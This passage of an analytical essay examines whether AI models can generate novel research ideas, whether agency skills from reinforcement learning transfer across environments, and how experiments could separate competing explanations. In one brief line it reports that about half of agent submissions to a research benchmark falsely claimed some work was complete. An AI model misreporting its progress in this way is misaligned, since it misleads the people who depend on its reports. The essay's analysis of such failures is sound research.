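The agent's selection process may have made the problem worse. It chose proposals through a tournament in which a model judged them only by their text, which would favour proposals with ambitious claims.

Kokotajlo's guess could still be right in a modified form. The people who proposed ideas had run similar experiments before, so their proposals probably reflected what they had learned from earlier failures. The agent had only read papers. The study's rules also didn't allow changes to a method after disappointing first results, which researchers normally make. If good ideas come from long experience with experiments, a model that can't work alone for long will have worse ideas as well as fewer finished projects.

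The 2026 shadow evaluations fit the modified guess, because the agents started from reasonable hypotheses and then dropped or weakened them. However, two projects are too few to settle the question.

### Can models tell which ideas are good?

Experts aren't very good at choosing ideas either, at least from a description. In the 2025 study, scores for proposals were only weakly correlated with scores for the finished projects in most cases. For the agent's ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to score lower on excitement once they were carried out.

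Si and colleagues also tested models as judges in 2024. The best one, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could tell the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter 53.3% of the time, slightly below the reviewers' 56.1% agreement with each other. When the same model saw two conference submissions rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. That task may have been easier because accepted papers describe methods that already have results, and the model may have seen some of the papers in training. People also agree more about finished papers. The results show that a model couldn't reliably choose the best of its own 4,000 ideas, but not that judging is a special weakness of models.

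A model may also tend to propose the same kind of research. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared models' proposals with the ideas behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those papers and asked each for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

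About 12% of the human ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 47% to 64% of the ideas from each of the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and between 22.5% and 38.7% of the models'. In a closer look at two of the models, the researchers found that people were about ten times as likely as those models to propose replacing part of an existing method. By the sorting model's scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined the problem slightly more precisely than the published papers did, but it still favoured connecting separate lines of work.

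With reasoning mode on, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Summaries of the full earlier papers didn't help either model. The increase with reasoning is some evidence against the view that models only need to work on an idea for longer, though thinking about an idea is very different from testing it. It fits the narrow-training explanation better, if models have learned a standard recipe for a plausible paper and extra reasoning makes them follow it more closely.

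The study probably makes models look narrower than they are. The models were told to look for gaps across several papers, which invites proposals to connect those papers, although other wordings gave similar results. Their ideas were first attempts, whereas the published ideas had survived months of work and peer review. The published ideas also came from thousands of teams, and a single researcher asked for 11,683 ideas would surely fall back on a few favourites. But the nine models came from five companies and all showed the same tendency, so a laboratory that replaced a varied group of people with a varied group of models would still lose some of its range of ideas.

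### Had any model produced an insight?

In 2025, Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any area of science. Abram Demski thought Wyeth might be wrong and asked for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model reportedly explained the problem and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online.

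The other examples were also hard to judge. An AI "co-scientist" had proposed five hypotheses, one of which matched a research team's unpublished finding. But the team had reportedly given the system a related published result, and five guesses are more likely to include a match than one. DeepMind's FunSearch had worked on a problem that already interested mathematicians, and found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. One participant objected that the language model had only written programs for a larger system. FunSearch had in effect divided up the stages of original work, with a model producing millions of candidates while software scored them and kept the search going.

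Another participant doubted that the stages separate neatly in people. A mathematician may think of five ways to generalise a result, reject four, fail with the fifth, and notice something useful along the way. If a model suggests the five ways and a person rejects four, it seems odd to give the person all the credit. On this view, observers who give the person all the credit will be surprised when models learn to reject ideas too.

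Wyeth still found the examples weak months later, and suspected that people reported only the suggestions that worked. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) found no case of a language model making a new conceptual discovery. It predicted years of argument over what counted as new and who deserved the credit, but suggested that successes might come most easily in pure mathematics.

The question as Wyeth first put it has been answered. He told Demski's readers that proving an open mathematical conjecture would count, provided nobody had invented it for the purpose, and models have since settled several, including Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. RAND's commentary was right about where success would come first, but it expressed doubt that an indisputable case would arrive soon. The first of these results appeared within a year.

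In a LessWrong discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one participant had already proposed the harder question of whether a model could generate and recognise scientific insights by itself at least as often as human scientists do. The rejected papers of 2026 suggest that the answer is still no outside the fields where a computer can check the result. It is also unclear whether any of the mathematical results contains the sort of idea RAND had in mind, one that people can grasp in words and build on.

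### Do models need to daydream?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* that models lack two things researchers have. Researchers keep learning, whereas a model's weights stay fixed, and Gwern knows of no one who produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories. Researchers also keep thinking when they aren't working on anything in particular, and may have an idea long after they stopped looking for it, while a model thinks only when someone prompts it.

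Gwern proposes a day-dreaming loop to fill the second gap. Software would pick two items at random from a store of facts and prompt a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second call would rate the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best results would go into the store, where they could combine with other items. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of which would produce nothing useful. Using people as a rough guide, Gwern guesses that background search might need up to twenty times as much computing power as ordinary use, and that a model could need even more. Few users would pay for that, but an AI company might, to train cheaper models on the resulting ideas.

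The loop relies on a good critic. Gwern argues that recognising a good idea is easier than having one, as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. That is clearly true of proofs, which Lean can check, but the judges of 2024 did barely better than chance on research proposals. Models also already seem to propose connections too readily. The loop might still find something new by pairing distant subjects, which Chen, Zhao and Cohan did not test because they gave their models only closely related papers.

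The argument about memory now looks too strong. The models that settled open conjectures in 2026 presumably worked with fixed weights, so a model can make a discovery without learning continually, though it may need many more attempts. The participant who reworded the question had told Wyeth that the useful question was whether a particular approach could produce insights with limited resources.

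## Do agency skills learned in one domain carry over to others?

Transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task the model never trained on, is the most direct test of the agency explanation. If agency is one general skill, a model that practises online shopping should also get better at household chores, but if it is a set of separate habits learned for particular tasks, the model should improve mostly on tasks similar to those it practised.

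Kokotajlo and Ruthenis nearly bet on this question in 2025, in the comments on *A Bear Case*. They agreed that staying on course through long tasks was the main thing AI still had to improve. Kokotajlo thought models had probably been improving at it, and that RL in many varied environments would probably produce general agency skills. Ruthenis also expected some transfer, but he thought the result would still be agency with a fixed horizon, and that models would reliably fail outside their training environments. Because both expected some transfer, finding a small amount wouldn't show which of them was right.

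### Where the habits come from

RL can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so agent training requires a model that at least sometimes shows habits such as abandoning a failing approach. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of such habits in two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

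A Qwen model and a Llama model went through the same 250 steps of RL on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers traced the difference to four behaviours:

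- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target back to the given numbers.

Before any RL, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama, and its score then rose as verification and backtracking became more common. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of these behaviours overall but still seldom backtracked.

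Gandhi and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write worked examples that showed the behaviours, and trained Llama briefly on them before the RL. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen had. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the benefit didn't come from writing longer answers. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as those with right ones. Llama had apparently learned a way of working from the examples, which RL could then reward.

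When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded. A different game might have favoured different habits, so even a model that starts with all four could lose some by training on one kind of task.

In their last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues investigated why Llama lacked the behaviours. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found few examples of verification or backtracking. They then selected documents that contained the behaviours, used a larger Qwen model to rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After the same RL, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Continued pretraining on a control set, rewritten by the same model in the same format but without the behaviours, helped little.

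These results link the agency and narrow-training explanations. Llama lacked two small-scale agency skills, probably because its training text rarely contained examples of them. The last experiment also shows transfer, since habits learned from general mathematical text helped with a number game. But mathematical text and number games are closely related, and a model that backtracks in Countdown may still persist with a failing chemistry experiment.

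### Training in one place and testing in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using five simulated environments: a web shop (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), a household (AlfWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each model in all five.

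| Training environment | 3B: gain there | 3B: average gain elsewhere | 7B: gain there | 7B: average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training added about 51 points for the smaller model in the environment where it was trained, but only 3.3 points in other environments. For the larger model, the gains were about 41 and 3.4 points.

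That seems to count against the idea of one general skill, though the comparison is slightly biased against it. Part of the large gain must come from learning each environment's interface. AlfWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent can improve a lot there just by learning which commands work, and there is no reason to expect that knowledge to help in a web shop. But some of the three-point gain elsewhere may also come from improvements that have little to do with agency, such as writing commands more tidily.

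The largest transfers came from specific habits that were useful in both tasks. After training on SearchQA, the 7B model's score in the web shop rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model had pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. The narrow-training explanation would predict this kind of transfer between two search tasks.

Training in one environment raised the score in a different one in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and test environment, but lowered it in 12. The worst case was the 7B model trained in BabyAI, whose web-shop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely on BabyAI's list of available actions at every step, which the shop doesn't provide. But the 3B model's web-shop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. The suggested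 cause should have affected both models, so it is at best part of the explanation.

One example concerns noticing when one is stuck. An agent trained on household tasks failed to answer a search question and kept issuing nearly identical searches. The agent trained on search also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific until it succeeded. The household agent had presumably learned to look in another room when an object was missing, but it didn't apply that lesson to a search engine. This is only one case, but across all the tests, more than a tenth of the errors came from overconfident agents that did not check their work, even in the environments where they had trained.

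Transfer from easy to hard tasks within an environment was much stronger than transfer between environments. After training only on the easier shopping tasks, the 7B model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Skills seem to transfer well to harder versions of the same work but poorly to work with different rules and a different interface.

### Broad and narrow practice

Kokotajlo expected general skills to come from training in many varied environments, so training in one environment at a time is a weak test of his view. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) compared categories of visual puzzle, some more varied than others. They trained a model on all but two of the environments in one category, then tested it on held-back environments from each of six categories.

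The researchers conclude that broad training transfers well and narrow training can hurt, though the second claim is better supported. Training on geometry lowered the score on multi-step puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1, perhaps because a model can solve many geometry tasks by estimating a single quantity at a glance, while it has to work through the puzzles in steps.

To support the claim that the most varied category transfers best, Meng and colleagues add up each category's gains across all six tests. The most varied category, "Cognition", which mixes mental rotation, pattern completion and spatial reasoning, ranks first with 33.1 points, and geometry ranks last with 17.1. But these totals include gains in the trained category itself. Without those gains, Cognition drops to fifth of six with 16.4 points, algorithmic tasks lead with 27.8, and geometry is still last with 10.5. The ranking therefore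 gives the claim little support.

Most of the gains were also in the same two test categories, cognition and logic, whichever category the model had trained on. Training on multi-step puzzles improved logic scores by 9.9 points, slightly more than the 9.0 points from training on logic itself. A shared reasoning skill would produce this pattern, but so would learning to give answers in the form the software requires, which any of the categories could teach.

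The researchers also trained models on one of four games and tested them on all four. Training on any of the other games helped a good deal with FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. On the remaining three games, training on a different game added about 4 points on average, compared with about 25 from training on the game itself. That ratio is somewhat better than the one Xi and colleagues found, but most of the benefit was again limited to the game the model trained on.

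### New combinations and longer jobs

Real work often requires an agent to carry information from one service to another. To book a restaurant for a traveller, it may need the arrival time from the airline and the address from the hotel. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) built training tasks of this kind by linking simulated services that deal with the same people, places or bookings. They trained Qwen3 models on single services first, then on two or more at once. The table gives the gain in the share of tasks completed, for combinations of services used in training and for new combinations of familiar services.

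| Model size | Practised combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | +6.7 points | +5.3 points |
| 4 billion | +30.0 points | +24.0 points |
| 8 billion | +28.0 points | +16.0 points |

Well over half of the gain carried over, compared with less than a tenth in the study of five environments. The models had already been trained on each service, so they didn't have to learn a new interface. Their ability to coordinate familiar services transferred.

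That ability seems to require practice at coordination. Yu and colleagues compared two copies of the 8B model trained with RL from the same starting point, one on single services and the other on linked ones. The copy trained on single services met all the goals of a multi-part task in 0% of the runs they examined, the copy trained on linked services in 8.3%, and the original model in 5%. The percentages look like counts out of about 60, so the difference between the two copies may be only five runs. Still, practice at separate parts of a job evidently did little to teach the model to do the whole job.

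*CrossEnv* also tests Ruthenis's idea of a fixed horizon. The longest training task took 14 tool calls, and the test tasks took 16 to 18 or 24 to 28. The 4B and 8B models improved at both lengths as training progressed, but the smallest model got worse at the longer tasks towards the end.

This counts against the strictest version of a fixed horizon, in which an agent would gain nothing on tasks longer than those it had practised. However, the score for these longer tasks was the average share of checks passed, so an agent that books the flight and hotel but forgets the restaurant still passes many of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show reliable completion in entirely new services or on much longer tasks. Ruthenis could also accept an extension to twice the practised length, because his main claim was that each further extension would need steeply more training.

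The researchers also sorted the tasks in outside benchmarks by how closely the wording of their instructions resembled the training tasks. Both of the larger models improved on average even on the least similar group, and greater similarity didn't consistently bring larger gains. This is some evidence against the narrow-training explanation, in which practice helps only with similar work. But wording is a rough measure of similarity, because instructions for ordering a pizza and booking a train share few words and may need almost the same sequence of actions.

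### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Agent training can produce general agency skills only if RL creates new skills or strengthens existing ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the RL of the time only strengthened existing skills.

Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before RL than after it.

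For example, a hypothetical model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would solve 1% of problems on the first attempt, but 92% at least once in 256 attempts. If RL made it always solve half of the problems and never solve the other half, its first-attempt score would rise to 50%, while its score over 256 attempts would fall to 50%. The model would be far more useful, but the range of problems it could solve would be smaller.

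Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The original model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that the RL-trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could have written them itself, though this test used only two problems.

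Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts, so the student could solve problems that had been beyond it. This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues, whose Llama model needed examples before RL could help it. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model to learn a new way of working should first find or write examples of it. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than its student and had learned to reason largely through RL. The result doesn't show where a leading model, with no stronger teacher, would get new habits.

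Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would change their result. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, but the original model still ended up with higher coverage. They suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their conclusion for RL that presents tasks in a planned order.

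Exploration is a separate problem, because RL needs some success to start from. In *Gym-V*, a model learning the box-pushing game Sokoban improved steadily when its instructions included the rules, but made almost no progress without them. One wrong push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, so a player who doesn't know the rules seldom earns a reward to learn from. Novel research often has the same problem, since nobody can tell the agent in advance which actions are possible.

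For long tasks, however, sharpening an ability is hard to distinguish from creating one. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step job right half the time, its chance of completing the job is about one in a million. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. RL has only sharpened the model's existing ability to do each step, but a practically impossible job has become feasible. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly not have revealed that the original model could do the job. Yue and colleagues studied short, self-contained problems, where this effect is much smaller.

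The *CrossEnv* models improved on pairs of services they had never practised using together. Much original work also combines familiar steps in new ways, so a model might do some novel work without learning any new basic skill, as long as it performs the old ones reliably enough to combine them.

If RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve, the loss would matter most for discoveries that a computer can check, where one success is enough even after thousands of failures. The models that settled open conjectures in 2026 had presumably gone through a great deal of RL, so any narrowing did not prevent such work. To tell whether RL helped, we would need to know how often the same models could have found those proofs before it.

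### Would more varied environments be enough?

AI companies are betting that training in varied environments favours general habits over tricks that work in only one. Supporters can reply that five environments, or even a few hundred, are too few to have this effect, and that general skill might appear only after training far broader than academic researchers can afford.

The reasoning is plausible, and the study of five environments gives it some support. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in the web shop and then in one further environment, its score in the crafting game rose by 10 to 16 points, compared with 7 after the web shop alone. But a second environment didn't always help. All three agents that trained on the crafting game and then in another environment got worse at household tasks.

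The argument also suits the firms that build and sell RL environments to AI companies. If too little variety explains every failure to transfer, every failure becomes a reason to buy more environments. AI companies benefit too, because they can tell investors that a known method will work if they spend more on it. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean its supporters should say roughly how many environments they think are needed, because otherwise no negative result could count against them.

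Some recent work suggests that the number of environments matters less than what they contain. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies existing environments to expose a particular agent's weaknesses. In a simulated house where the task is to put a clean mug on the desk, the software might hide the mug in a drawer, remove a command that lets the agent jump between rooms, or add a second chore after the first. It monitors the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness, changes the environment to target it, and uses new attempts to check that the task is still solvable and usefully challenging.

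On a benchmark of real software problems, the researchers gave agents equal numbers of original, newly generated and modified environments. The benefit of adding more original or generated environments levelled off, while adding more modified ones kept helping. The gain over ordinary environments was at most 9 points across their benchmarks. Most of the researchers work for Google Cloud, which sells computing power and tools for building agents, so they have a commercial interest in agent training, though their result is unfavourable to companies that simply sell environments in bulk.

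*CrossEnv* points the same way. Its 8B model beat another model of the same size on three of four outside benchmarks, despite training on about a quarter as many examples (2,954). Yu and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba, caution that the number of examples doesn't measure how much computing power each model used.

Neither study shows that agency carries over from one field to another. Huang and colleagues tested their agents on unseen tasks from the same benchmarks, so an agent that practised on software was tested on software. Their method might make an agent excellent in each field in turn, which is roughly what Ruthenis predicted when he said RL would add to a model's stock of "agency templates".

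### What larger models suggest

All these training experiments used small models, with at most seven billion parameters in Xi and colleagues' work and eight billion in Yu and colleagues'. Across these sizes, model size made no clear difference to transfer. The 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models gained almost the same amount in unfamiliar environments, and the 8B model in *CrossEnv* lost more of its gain on new combinations than the 4B model did. But the range is narrow, and the leading models are much larger and have trained on far more tasks.

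Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 because they don't know which tasks those models were trained on and can't train a copy with some of those tasks left out. They can only test whether a finished model does well on a task its developer probably didn't train it on.

The untrained scores in *Gym-V* are one such test. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 73 across ten groups of visual tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 37 and GPT-5.2 averaged 30. On the board, card and tile games, Gemini scored 64 and the other two about 20. All three models can work as software agents, so such wide gaps would be surprising if the tasks mainly required general agency. But even an agent with excellent habits could fail because it misread the images or, in the games, because it saw only the current screen, with no record of earlier moves.

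Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give more support to transfer, since the benchmark's environments were meant to be unfamiliar. But OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, in which case the results would be closer to the easy transfer between tasks of one kind. METR found that models improved at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, as one would also expect if practice on clean tasks carried over to messy ones, at least within software.

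In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered well from software errors but not from a failing research approach, which suggests where the transfer of agency skills may stop. Broken programs produce error messages, which are common in software practice, but when a weak research idea produces a disappointing result, the agent has to interpret it for itself. The model didn't learn to do this over six days of successful repairs.

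## What evidence would separate the explanations?

So far, each explanation can account for most of the results. Ruthenis and Kokotajlo ran into this problem early and spent much of their January 2025 exchange looking for a result that would change one of their minds.

### The tests the disputants proposed

Ruthenis first proposed testing whether an AI could invent a new field of science. He thought a model could fake anything less by filling in templates, though he said a minor field would count. Others objected that people rarely start new fields, and that by the time an AI did so there would be little time left to prepare. Nobody seems to have credited a model with a new field by late 2026. This does little to separate the explanations, because they all predict that systems whose ordinary research papers still get rejected won't invent new fields.

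Kokotajlo, who doesn't write code, suggested a more immediate test in which he would describe a machine-learning experiment or a website in plain language, and agents would produce it at least as quickly and as well as a competent professional. Models have come close. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments almost unaided, and METR's software time horizons have passed 16 hours. It remains unclear whether a client who can't read code could trust the result, since about half the submissions to *Into the Unknown* falsely claimed that some work was complete. Even a clear pass would not favour either Kokotajlo's agency explanation or the narrow-training one, because companies have trained models in programming more than in any other job.

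He also proposed giving an agent his notes on an alignment research agenda. The agent would carry out the agenda and return with a write-up, with one 20-minute chat with him per day. Ruthenis expected agents to manage this at about the same time as they reached his own milestone. He said they might manage it sooner, but that this wouldn't convince him, since an agent could still use templates to do a job of fixed length.

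Agents would probably fail Kokotajlo's test today, but nobody has run it as he described it. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, whose agents never produced a valid paper from a scientist's written direction. Those agents had nobody to talk to, while Kokotajlo's test includes daily chats. But the 135 papers took 1,943 hours in all, or about 14 hours each, so a typical agent would have stopped on its own before its second chat. One well-timed conversation might still have helped, because a scientist could have objected when an agent dropped part of the plan.

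Ruthenis later replaced the new field of science with a test that has three conditions:

- the difficulty of the research problems a model can solve keeps growing, with no evident bound, as it gets more serial computation, meaning a single line of work in which each step builds on the last;
- it grows much faster with serial computation than with parallel computation, meaning many separate attempts;
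- the human attention required stays constant or grows very slowly.

He added the second condition because OpenAI's o3 might otherwise have already passed by sampling thousands of chains of thought and giving the most common answer. The test is meant to detect an agent that corrects itself and thinks strategically, since only such an agent gets much more from one long run than from many short ones.

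No finite experiment can show growth without bound, so researchers would instead look for gains in runs much longer than the training tasks. The existing evidence is thin. Longer runs were no better in *Into the Unknown*, but the comparison was between different papers. A proper test would give the same agent the same open-ended problems, once as a single long run and once as many short runs with the same total budget.

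Even that comparison depends on how the best short run is chosen. Suppose each short attempt has a 1% chance of success. With a perfect checker, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, so a long run with the same budget must succeed more often than that. Without a checker, one of the 100 has to be picked at random, and the long run needs to beat only 1%. In fields without checkers, a model could therefore pass this test with hardly any strategic thinking.

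### Why mathematics might pass the test cheaply

Kokotajlo asked whether Ruthenis would be persuaded by a model that solved some easy Olympiad problems with a million tokens of reasoning, and a fair share of the medium problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, with a billion. Ruthenis said he would not. The rules for checking a proof are short enough for a model to learn completely, so within one chain of thought it could write candidate proofs and check each one until it found one that worked. With more tokens, it could try more candidates and its score would rise, but no attempt would build on an earlier failure. Making the attempts in parallel would work just as well, so the result would not meet his second condition.

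Ruthenis would accept the same scaling on METR's tasks, or on mathematics if the published reasoning showed the model approaching the problem strategically. Kokotajlo pointed out that reasoning models already tried ideas, failed and backtracked much as people do. Ruthenis had been reading the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and agreed that it wasn't brute force, but he didn't see the kind of strategy that would make a billion tokens productive.

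The open conjectures that models settled in 2026 don't show whether models learn from their failed attempts, because the proofs may have come from just generating and checking candidates. Researchers could test this fairly directly by stopping a long run partway, deleting the failed attempts from its record, and letting it continue. The model's success rate should fall if it was learning from those failures, but not if it was only generating and checking.

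If an agent passed Ruthenis's test, that would be strong evidence against his version of the learning-method explanation. The test is less useful for deciding between missing agency skills and narrow training, because an agent that passes presumably has both the skills and enough practice, and an agent that fails could lack either.

### Why crossing length with familiarity is not enough

The obvious experiment is to vary task length and familiarity separately. As an invented example, an agent might complete 90% of short familiar tasks, 70% of short unfamiliar ones and 50% of long familiar ones. How often should it complete long unfamiliar tasks if length and unfamiliarity each reduce its success rate separately?

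A common assumption is that the effects add in log-odds, which means that each one multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The odds are 9 to 1 on short familiar tasks, 2.33 to 1 on short unfamiliar ones and 1 to 1 on long familiar ones. Unfamiliarity therefore divides the odds by about 3.9. Dividing the odds on long familiar tasks by the same factor gives 0.26 to 1 for long unfamiliar tasks, a success rate of about 21%.

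Another assumption is that a long task is a chain of short ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. If a system succeeds on 90% of short familiar tasks and 50% of long ones, a long task is equivalent to about 6.6 short ones, because 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about 0.5. If the system succeeds on 70% of short novel tasks, its expected success rate on long novel tasks is 0.7 to the power 6.6, or about 10%. A researcher who observed 10% could report either that novelty makes length twice as damaging or that the two don't interact, depending on the assumption.

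Nor does either figure identify the cause. Suppose that on familiar work the agent makes a mistake in 20% of the short stages and repairs half of them, which leaves the 10% failure rate. Two different agents could then fail at 30% of unfamiliar stages:

| | Mistakes per unfamiliar stage | Share repaired | Short tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that lacks practice in the field | 60% | half | 70% | 10% |
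| Agent that stops checking its work in a new field | 30% | none | 70% | 10% |

The two agents score the same in every condition, so to tell them apart a researcher has to change something and see what improves. For example, if a scaffold got the second agent to repair half of its mistakes again, that agent would complete 85% of short tasks and about 34% of long ones. The same scaffold would not help the first agent, which already repairs half of its mistakes.

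### Changing one thing at a time

One experiment would train agency in one field and test it in a distant one. Two copies of a model would get equal amounts of software training, one on long projects full of setbacks and the other on short exercises. Both would then attempt long tasks in a field such as chemistry. The short-exercise copy controls for the general benefit of training, so any difference between the copies would come from practice on long projects.

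In the study by Xi and colleagues, each new environment also brought new commands, which may have hidden some transfer. Teaching every copy the new commands on trivial tasks beforehand would remove part of that problem.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) comes closer to isolating the habits. The study trained models on long worked solutions to Countdown, the number game, which contain plenty of searching, backtracking and verification but little mathematical knowledge. It concluded that the structure of the reasoning can improve performance on other tasks more than the subject matter does, and that larger models transfer more of what they learn. This favours the agency explanation, though problems that fit in one chain of thought are very different from a research project.

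A different experiment would give the model practice on short tasks in an unfamiliar field and then test it on long ones there. In the invented example, practice might raise success on the short tasks from 70% to 90%. If the model lacked only familiarity, its success on long tasks should rise from 10% to about 50%. If long tasks need skills that short ones don't teach, the gain should be much smaller.

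Researchers could also have a person or a scaffold take over one function at a time, such as writing the plan, noticing that the agent is stuck, or checking the finished work. Scaffolds that keep records have helped, but few studies isolate the other functions. Results with human helpers are harder to interpret, because an expert who says "stop" at the right moment is using knowledge of the field as well as general judgement. A fair comparison would also interrupt the agent at random moments.

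| Experiment | Missing agency skills | Narrow training | Inefficient learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on long software projects, test on long tasks in a distant field | Large gain | Little gain beyond shared tools and formats | Little gain unless the training is enormous |
| Train on short tasks in a new field, test on long tasks there | Smaller gain than the short-task scores imply | About the gain the short-task scores imply | Short tasks themselves improve slowly |
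| Tell the agent when it is stuck, with no hint about the subject | Large gain in every field | Small gain in unfamiliar fields | Gain that disappears when the help stops |
| Give hints about the subject, with no help in managing the work | Small gain on long tasks | Large gain | Gain on that problem, and little on the next |

The learning-method explanation, in the last column, is the hardest to test because it is about how much practice models need to improve. Even a large gain after a billion practice tasks would be consistent with it. To test it, researchers could invent a field with its own rules, give models and people the same lessons, and plot how quickly each improves.

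### What could spoil the experiments

Test items, or similar ones, may be in the training data. Asking scientists for unpublished directions, as Lee and colleagues did, makes it unlikely that the answers are in the training data, but the data may still cover the surrounding field well. It would help to have a measure of that coverage that doesn't depend on the model's score. Citation counts are a crude one. The older papers in that study had between 32 and 428 citations and the new ones had at most six, but the two groups also cover different subjects.

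Novel tasks also tend to be longer and harder to check. Stating the success conditions in advance helps, but a stricter design would use problems that a computer can check and show the agent the result of the check in only half of the runs. This would vary the feedback while keeping length and novelty the same.

The largest gap in the evidence is a fair comparison with humans. An experienced chemist has practised chemistry for years, so when the chemist beats a model at a new chemistry problem, the reason may be practice, agency or faster learning. A fairer test would compare the model with people who have had about as much practice at that kind of task. This is impossible to arrange for most subjects, because models have read far more than any person but have much less practical experience. An invented field would come closest, since neither people nor models would have practised it.

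### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can try to find the training documents behind a model's answer instead of guessing how familiar the problem is. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

The ideal way to measure a document's effect on an answer would be to remove it and train the model again, but that takes far too much compute, so researchers estimated the effect with influence functions. For a document x, the influence is −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x), where ∇L(x) describes how training on the document pushes the weights, ∇f describes how a change in the weights alters the probability of the answer, and H describes how strongly the rest of the training resists the change. As a check, they removed influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning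 set and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

One study ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two language models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope between two points. For the 7B model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For many of the arithmetic questions, steps of the answer did appear elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

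The influential documents mostly showed how to solve the type of problem being asked. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. The models seem to have learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers.

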